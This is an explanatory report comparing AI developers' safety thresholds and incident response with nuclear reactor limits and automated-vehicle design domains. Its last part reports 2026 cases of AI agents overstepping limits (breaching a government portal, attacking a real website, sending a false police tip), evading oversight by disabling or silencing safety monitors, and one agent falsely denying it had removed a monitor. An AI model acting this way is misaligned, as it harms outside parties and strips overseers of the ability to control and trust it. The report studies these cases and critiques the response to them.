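OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which is outside the framework, contains the closest equivalent to a reactor's required action and completion time. If the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

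This rule has a measured signal, an action and a deadline, and the work stops if staff remain unsure. In November OpenAI added a way to carry it out. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that checks whether each research job still has permission to use a model. Control Room can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and it refuses all requests if it fails.

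OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If both half-hour periods run in full, a model could continue for just over an hour. That is much less than the 12 hours Astra needed to break into an operating system, but copying a password takes seconds. The research systems must therefore stay isolated while people decide what to do.

The August announcement did not state who could restart a paused job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its public release. It also reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the authority stays inside the organisation.

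### Restricting the users instead of the model

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It cited a large increase in the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

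OpenAI released Astra widely but limited its most advanced cyber functions to vetted users. It gave the same Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, but offered that model only to a small group of approved customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Restricted release gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tool. It does not protect against a model that acts harmfully during training or testing, so OpenAI's Critical level also requires safeguards during development. The Mythos decision shows that a developer can act cautiously without a numerical threshold. But outsiders had no published value for judging whether Anthropic should have restricted the model, or whether it could safely release a similar one two months later.

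### What the law adds

The European Union and California both regulate the developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices meet both sets of rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Who sets the capability limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |
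| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign this voluntary code must define measurable levels of risk, justify which they accept and include a safety margin | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents | The developer |

Both laws use numerical thresholds to determine which models and developers they cover, but neither sets a numerical limit on what a model may be able to do. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law applies from 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

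SB 53 gives a developer's own promises legal force. If a developer's framework requires a halt and the developer continues, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, whereas a US reactor owner needs the NRC's approval before changing a limit in its licence. The law may also encourage vague promises, which are harder to break, because it penalises violations but lets developers choose what to promise.

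The EU goes further by letting an outside authority intervene. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore challenge a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. However, the AI Act doesn't set a level of cyber ability at which a developer must stop.

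### The dispute over vague thresholds

Critics argue that such frameworks commit developers to little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online forum post about the 2025 revision, objects that OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. It is particularly worried about the cyber thresholds and points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that might be Critical and was still rewriting the framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, welcomes the new capability levels and a higher security standard, but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

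Developers reply that the science does not yet support fixed numbers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It argues that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that nobody has seen before. OpenAI has proposed basing shared limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

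The developers' argument is right about the permitted value, but that is only one of the six items. A precise number without an analysis behind it could be as misleading as the leak limit at Davis-Besse, which the plant met while acid ate through the steel. A developer does not need a better theory of AI risk to set a date for the next test, a deadline for a halt, or a rule that someone outside the company must agree before work resumes. OpenAI, for example, could set its 30-minute deadline without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

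## What happens when software lets a vehicle leave the conditions it was designed for?

A carmaker can state its design limits more concretely than an AI developer can, because it can list the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it designed an automated driving function to work. Engineers call this list the *operational design domain* (ODD).

Tesla's Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed, is a well-documented example. It is a *Level 2* system on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The first two columns below give limits that Tesla stated to its customers. The third illustrates how a car could check them.

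| Condition | Tesla's stated limit | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Highways with a central divider, not city streets | Satellite position and a map |
| Cross-traffic | None | Map of junctions and ramps |
| Lane markings | Clear | Camera |
| Curves | No sharp bends | Map, or sideways acceleration |
| Weather | No bad weather with poor visibility | Camera and rain sensor |

A carmaker can apply such a list in three ways. It can put a sentence in the owner's manual, which works only if the driver reads, remembers and obeys it. It can make the car warn the driver, who may ignore the warning. Or it can write software that refuses to engage outside the domain, and hands control back to the driver or brings the car to a safe stop if conditions change during the drive. In a reactor, these would correspond to a written instruction, an alarm and an automatic shutdown.

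### Williston: the software classified the road but did not refuse it

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h), and neither its driver nor the software braked. The car drove under the truck's trailer, killing its driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate carmakers, published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

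The highway had a central median, but vehicles could cross it from side roads. Tesla had written in the manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for roads where drivers enter and leave by ramps. This limit was meant to keep the car away from crossing traffic, which Autopilot could not reliably detect, but the car encountered it on this highway.

The software already classified roads, using satellite positioning and commercial map data. It classified a two-lane road earlier in the trip as "non-preferred" and limited the speed there to 5 mph above the legal limit. It classified the crash road as "preferred" and allowed up to 90 mph. The classification affected the permitted speed but not whether Autopilot could be switched on.

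The classification of preferred roads also differed from the manual. A road with a divider could count as preferred, but the manual required limited access. Even if Tesla had locked Autopilot to preferred roads, it could still have run on the road where the driver died. This was a translation error, like those at the nuclear plants whose procedures did not match their design.

Warnings did not help much either. The car estimated the driver's attention from the turning force of hands on the wheel, and above 45 mph it could wait one to five minutes before its first warning. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time. It displayed seven warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. Touching the wheel was enough to restart the sequence.

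The NTSB also blamed the truck driver for failing to give way. In September 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers use software to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees recalls, to check that they did. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a way of checking, but would act if it found a pattern of defects.

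### Mountain View and Tesla's answer

A lock based on road type would not have prevented the next fatal crash, described in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), because it happened on a divided freeway. On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X into the paved wedge where an exit lane split off. The car hit a barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, who was probably playing a game on a phone.

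The lane markings there had faded, and Tesla had told drivers not to use Autosteer on such roads. The system briefly lost track of the lane line as the car moved left, but gave no alert. To make the limit usable, the system would have needed to measure how well the camera could see the markings and take a specified action when that measure fell too low.

In the Mountain View crash, the steering error began 5.9 seconds before impact. At the time, Autopilot let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes in some highway conditions. A UN rule applied in Europe required a visual warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its European cars were designed to comply. Much shorter deadlines were therefore feasible, but even 15 seconds is longer than the time between the steering error and the impact.

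Tesla rejected restricting Autopilot by location, telling the NTSB that design-domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The other five carmakers described steps they were taking.

Tesla's position has some logic, since the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to supervise and ordinary cruise control also works on any road, but it depends on drivers paying attention and understanding the system's limits. When the NTSB asked for studies of how drivers used Autopilot, Tesla's lawyers replied that the company had no data analysis of user habits. Tesla had therefore not shown that drivers were choosing suitable roads.

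In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver also died. More than 34 roads and private driveways met that highway within about five miles. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reported that the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit where the system could run as a contributing cause. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*, the NTSB's chair wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in October 2021 that the company had still not responded to the 2017 recommendations. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives closing dates for several related recommendations, but not for the one on software restrictions.

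### The recall, and whether it worked

NHTSA eventually found a pattern. It analysed 956 reported crashes and excluded those that were unrelated or lacked data, which left 467, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering. Foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that weak controls on a capable system had left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do.

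Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, more than six years after the NTSB's recommendation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy, a five-part software update.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering without realising it | An option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, so that cancelling the steering also cancels the cruise control |
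| Drivers can engage Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers lose attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs |
| Alerts are too small | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

On the design domain, covered in the second row, Tesla tightened Autopilot's attention checks off the highway instead of preventing drivers from using it there. The suspension does lock drivers out through software, but only after they have been inattentive, whatever type of road they are on.

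In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a review of the remedy. It had found 20 crashes, including all three types, in cars that already had the update. With the cabin camera covered, its test centre found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. In cars already on the road, the single-pull option was off unless the owner turned it on, and testers could change the setting while driving.

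The number of crashes depends on how far people drove, so twenty crashes alone do not show that the remedy failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update. The camera test is better evidence of a weakness, though it covers only one situation.

NHTSA has since extended its scrutiny to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system. In March 2026 the agency moved its investigation of the system to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a possible recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and issues including poor visibility and whether the system warns drivers adequately.

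### Safety performance indicators

Tesla could have counted the share of Autopilot miles driven on roads with cross-traffic, set a maximum, and restricted the software when drivers exceeded it. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles and other products, calls for measures of this kind. UL, which publishes it, calls it claim-based. The standard lists topics that a developer must address in a safety case but does not prescribe a design. The current edition dates from March 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023).

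A *safety performance indicator* is a measured value, with a threshold, that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds in use. It can track the vehicle's behaviour or an assumption about its surroundings, such as how often pedestrians step into the road. If the value crosses the threshold, the developer looks for the cause and corrects the vehicle, the procedures or the safety case. Serious crashes are too rare to give an early signal, so the most useful indicators count smaller failures.

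Suppose a driverless taxi company claims that its cars detect pedestrians early enough to stop. All the figures here are invented.

- **Measured rate:** late or missed detections per 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. A car cannot report a person it never detected, so a slower and more thorough program checks the recordings afterwards.
- **Threshold:** 1 per 1,000, the rate assumed in the safety case, checked every week.
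- **Response:** within 24 hours, stop driving in the conditions where the rate is too high. An independent reviewer must approve the return to service.

The fleet has 20,000 encounters a week and normally misses 10 people, a rate of 0.5 per 1,000. If misses are independent, chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one week in 290. One week the results are as follows:

| Conditions | Encounters | Misses | Misses per 1,000 |
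|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain at night | 500 | 6 | 12 |
| All other conditions | 19,500 | 7 | 0.36 |
| Whole fleet | 20,000 | 13 | 0.65 |

The fleet as a whole is within the threshold, but in heavy rain at night the rate is 12 times the threshold. If the true rate in those conditions were 1 per 1,000, six or more misses would occur by chance in only about one in 70,000 such weeks. The company should remove heavy rain at night from the domain until it fixes the problem. A fleet-wide average would have hidden this, so the company must calculate the indicator separately for each important condition.

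The standard leaves much to the developer's judgment. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, explains that companies need to address only the items that matter for their product. This flexibility is sensible for a new technology, but a company could choose an easy threshold or leave out the condition in which its cars perform worst.

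### A taxi that slowed down for floodwater but did not stop

Waymo's taxis have no driver to take over. In April 2026, some of them drove into floodwater in Texas. The date comes from Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) and WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
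|---|---|
| 4 April | An empty taxi gets stuck in high water in San Antonio and has to be pulled out |
| 20 April | Another empty taxi enters a flooded 40 mph road in the city, and a creek sweeps it away |
| 20 April | Waymo tightens its weather restrictions and changes its maps, and by this date all affected cars have an interim update |
| 24 April | Waymo begins a recall of 3,791 vehicles |

The design relied on the taxi staying out of water it could not cross. On faster roads, however, the software could correctly detect standing water but only slow the car when it should have stopped.

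According to the published accounts, Waymo discovered the problem when cars were stranded, not when an indicator crossed a threshold. It reacted on the day it lost the second taxi, 16 days after the first incident. Fox Business's report of the regulator's account doesn't mention that first incident. Waymo also temporarily paused its San Antonio service and limited where its taxis could drive in extreme weather while it worked on further safeguards. Because it owns the whole fleet, it could narrow every car's operating domain at once, without relying on owners to choose a setting.

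### Who decides when the taxis may return?

Waymo's taxis also drove past signs closing freeway ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, promising to keep them off freeways until it had a fix.

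By November the taxis were evidently back on freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said that three had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Days later Waymo filed a new recall over taxis entering closed lanes. Hale's (2026) *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles and follows 11 such entries. Waymo said the problem had caused no collisions or injuries. The company had no final fix, so the taxis stayed off freeways.

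Waymo had imposed the May restriction itself, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it needed anyone's permission to lift it. After the November order, Waymo alone could no longer decide to return to California's freeways. This arrangement is closer to the rule for a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit.

An earlier Waymo recall shows why an outside check matters. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because its taxis had passed stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the fix. A growing fleet or closer attention could explain part of that, so a better measure is the number of illegal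 passes per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses, before and after the update. But the repeated incidents show that the fix was incomplete.

### What the UN rules require

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation, which the vehicle-rules tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life and continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026).

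According to the summary of the global text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must also present a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. A manufacturer therefore cannot answer, as Tesla did, that the driver chooses the environment. The vehicle itself must recognise the limits of the conditions it was designed for and respond safely.

Under an older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, an automated lane keeping system may engage only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Before the car leaves those conditions, the system must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system must bring the car to a stop, starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the prompt. The new rules also cover vehicles with no driver to take over, which must reach a safe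 state on their own.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the new texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This approach suits software that changes every few weeks, but it works only if the monitoring is good. In spring 2026, the UN group still listed the practical side of that monitoring as further work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

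Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, because countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind Regulation No. 185, but it has joined the one behind the global technical regulation. That regulation will bind Tesla and Waymo in the US only if NHTSA writes it into American rules.

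## What followed when AI agents crossed their limits in use?

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A carmaker can list the roads on which its software may drive, but an agent looking for a statistic may visit any website, and nobody can write a rule for each one. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents did things staff had not intended. Most happened in the companies' own tests, but some affected outsiders, including an Australian government agency and an American police department.

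### Instructions, permissions and closed environments

Suppose an agent has to practise filling in a government form without sending it. Its operator can instruct it in writing to stop before the last step. Alternatively, separate software can control the permission to send, and can block the form whatever the agent has concluded. The operator can also restrict the environment, for example by giving the agent a copy of the website that is not connected to the real one.

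In a similar test, Anthropic relied on an instruction telling its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to stop before the final submission. The model submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Software that blocked every submission would have prevented the error without anyone having to identify the last page.

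A practice copy would also have worked, but only if the agent could not leave it. In another Anthropic test, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

Staff may also think a restriction is in place when it is not. In several cyber tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The instruction made matters worse by giving the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

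Sometimes an agent's environment makes its instructions hard to follow. In April 2026, OpenAI told a group of agents to complete a workbook using only local files, but a fault in the file system kept them from reading each other's files. One agent uploaded the workbook to a public website so that the others could download it. OpenAI repaired the fault and later replaced the instruction with a technical restriction by disabling live internet access during training, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

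Anthropic noted that many of its own cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. An agent given such a task needs to be told what to do if it cannot finish, such as stop and report the obstacle. Reactor operators have a default rule for situations that no listed action fits, but these agents apparently had no equivalent rule that they reliably followed.

Instructions can also change as agents pass them on. In October, an OpenAI agent was given the rule never to disable a safety monitor. When it handed part of the work to a second agent, it weakened the rule to "as appropriate", and both agents took this as permission to remove the monitor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). US nuclear rules forbid this kind of translation error, and the new wording fails the IAEA's test for a clear limit.

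Agents that almost always follow an instruction will still break it many times if they do enough work. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access. If agents broke an instruction once in every 100,000 runs, 481 million runs would contain about 4,800 breaches. An enforced permission can also have faults, but it does not depend on the agent interpreting the rule correctly every time.

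### The incidents of 2026

The table lists seven incidents or groups of incidents. Notification times count from the day the company detected the problem, unless otherwise noted.

| Incident | Stated limit | What revealed it | Time to detection | Time to notification | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a cyber test reaches real systems, January | Model told it had no internet access | A further search of records in August | About 7 months | By 9 September | Much wider search of records |
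| Anthropic: three similar incidents, the earliest in April | Model told it had no internet access | A review of records begun on 23 July | About 3 months for the earliest | 4 days | Stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July |
| OpenAI: agents exchange messages on public websites, by June | Test instructions barred it | Outside researchers published it in September | Unclear, but weeks before publication | No public disclosure before the researchers' report | Activity on one site stopped after visits from OpenAI-linked addresses |
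| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal, 19 June | The portal's access restrictions | A later review of records | 54 days | 29 days | Emailed the agency and offered technical information |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | No logging in or sharing personal information | A later review of records | 72 days | 10 days | Cut live internet access for all internal evaluations |
| OpenAI: agent suppresses safety alerts, 3 October | No Slack messages during a search | Unclear | At most 17 days | Public report 17 days after the event | Added a check that blocks attempts to disable monitoring |
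| OpenAI: agent removes a monitor, 6 October | Never disable the monitor | Unclear | Same day | Public report after 14 days | Added a check that blocks attempts to disable monitoring |

The websites in the third row included a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. The agents kept going, and one posted a way for the others to continue, according to the researchers cited by Fortune (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that outside investigators found ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used as message boards.

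The stated limit did not cover the false tip, because Haiku 4.5's instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. The model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide. It sent the police an invented sighting and left the optional name and contact fields blank. Based on the record, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says this view may change.

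The October dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* and The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In the first case, the agent treated an instruction not to post in Slack, a workplace messaging service, as a reason to suppress safety alerts. The monitor kept recording findings, but no person received them. In the second, the user asked the agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, and it falsely said it had not.

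Public records give an incomplete picture of how common such incidents are. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* earlier in the year. The catalogue includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's safety reports, three from an OpenAI post and two that companies shared anonymously. The counts may differ largely because some companies publish more than others, just as reports of design errors at US reactors rose when inspectors looked harder. METR could not rule out that companies had missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

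OpenAI measured a rate for one of its cases. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors flagged 2.15% of the summaries the model wrote for its own later use, because they contained instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.27%, about an eighth as high. This rate could serve as a safety performance indicator if it had a threshold and a required response.

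### How long the breaches went unnoticed

The Medicare case is the best documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the Medicare public health insurance scheme.

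| Australian date | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 1 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 4 |

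The whole process took 92 days, and for 59% of that time OpenAI did not know about the breach. A faster email could have saved at most 29 days. (The figure of 84 days for OpenAI's delay, in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, counts from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States.)

OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That would be a reason to delay a full account, but OpenAI could have sent a first warning and noted that the facts were uncertain. The agency needed to know early to preserve its records and repair the flaw.

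The email went to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. OpenAI's policy for reporting flaws in other organisations' software is generally to use the recipient's own reporting channel. This is reasonable for a researcher who has only noticed a weakness, but OpenAI's agent had already used the flaw to read internal files and write a small test file to the server. Services Australia therefore had to investigate an intrusion as well as repair the flaw. The minister for the public service, Katy Gallagher, conceded that the agency could also have handled the mailbox better.

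Anthropic took longer, 72 days, to find the police tip, but then reported it within ten days. It notified the police department on 8 October after finishing a technical review, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*.

OpenAI's smaller cases also went undetected for days or months. The company took ten days to discover that a model had used someone else's exposed access key without authorisation, and 22 days to find the first of a set of strange self-written instructions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one unauthorised file upload to October 2025. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered it about seven months later, on 25 May 2026.

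The companies found many of these breaches by searching old records, and such a search covers only the records that somebody thinks to include. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across those tests, which contained the January incident. Late discovery also lets the behaviour continue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that agents in a cyber test had set up a secret message board, which they used throughout May and June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

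### Had anyone set a deadline?

At least one reporting deadline existed before the incidents. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that OpenAI had signed the code when the company said that no clear standard existed for reporting misalignment. If the five-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, the report would have been due on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI sent its email. But the code requires reports to European authorities, not to an agency in Australia, and OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious enough.

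California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to weaken monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has not established why the agent in its second October case removed the monitor and then denied it, and whether the case qualifies depends partly on the reason.

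OpenAI set its own deadlines on 16 September, six days after the email to Australia, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and investigators then assign it to one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the target times for publication:

| Track | Target |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
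| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, including cases that may require notifying outsiders | No fixed time |

A reactor's deadlines get shorter as less protection remains, whereas OpenAI's framework has no deadline for its most complex cases. Delaying publication makes sense because attackers could use an unrepaired flaw, but this does not justify waiting to tell the flaw's owner privately. The framework could require private notice within, say, two days of discovery and still let publication wait.

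Which track a case follows also depends on how staff classify it. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but treated the wiki messages as misalignment similar to cases it had already described. The distinction is reasonable, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and only posted unwanted pages on the wiki. But the wiki's moderators were outsiders too, and they spent time removing those pages without knowing where they came from.

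### How serious were the breaches?

The companies and the affected authorities largely agree about the damage, but not about how serious the incidents were.

| Incident | Company's assessment | Authority's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. It said its models "took actions we did not intend" | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saw no evidence of a broader compromise but called the situation "obviously unacceptable". A taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence |
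| False police tip | Anthropic put it among cases with minimal real-world impact, significantly less severe than its earlier cyber incidents | Philadelphia police found no intrusion but stressed the seriousness of fabricated information about a homicide. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable" |

Albanese's words come from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and Anthropic's assessment from its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The companies mainly judge the harm that occurred, while the authorities also consider the delay and what might have happened. The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to their crime centre. A better-written false tip might have reached a detective, so the small impact is better evidence about the department's filter than about Anthropic's limits.

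The only available severity ratings for the October incidents are OpenAI's own. Neither incident was rated P0, the highest level and the only one that pages the security team immediately. Yet according to Mediafax, OpenAI's expanded monitoring treats an unauthorised upload like the April workbook as P0. This may be because the upload exposed data, while the October incidents apparently caused no direct harm. But without a working monitor, staff may not find out about harm. A nuclear plant that loses a required instrument has to act even if nothing else seems wrong, and the loss of a safety monitor should be treated the same way.

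OpenAI has two possible explanations for the October behaviour. The agents may have been too eager to finish their tasks and failed to understand why monitoring mattered, or they may tend to evade monitoring in particular. The company plans to distinguish between these explanations by running paired tests, restarting agents repeatedly from the same point, and examining the models' internal activity. Clearer instructions might help if the agents were too eager, but if they tend to evade monitoring, OpenAI can rely only on controls the agents cannot change. OpenAI should plan for evasion until it knows which explanation is right.

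### Stopping, and starting again

Anthropic's decision to stop evaluations was the closest equivalent to a reactor's required action. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all cyber evaluations the same day, before it knew how many incidents had occurred. After the October findings, it cut live internet access for every internal evaluation. Developers normally run public tests of web search on the live internet, so Anthropic dropped some of those tests or moved them offline.

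The cutoff will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. The measures blocked every reported case in Anthropic's tests. This kind of test is necessary but weak, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. A more convincing test would use new cases written by people who had not seen the measures, with a required detection rate set in advance.

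Anthropic itself decides when the condition is met. It made a similar arrangement over the summer, when it moved some teams to security work. Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its previous job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Both companies have also added automatic controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Like a reactor trip, the program acts automatically when it finds either, blocking the action before it runs, ending the task and alerting a person.

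OpenAI's customers can use a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The agent does not wait for the review, so it may finish a harmful action before the monitor stops the conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems and advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

OpenAI has found several cases inside the company in which agents launched new software with monitoring switched off, though the agents themselves were still monitored. It plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that does not meet this requirement. This would resemble an LCO, because work could continue only while its monitoring met a stated minimum. The plan is not yet in effect, and neither of the October runs stopped automatically.

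### The European Commission's inquiry

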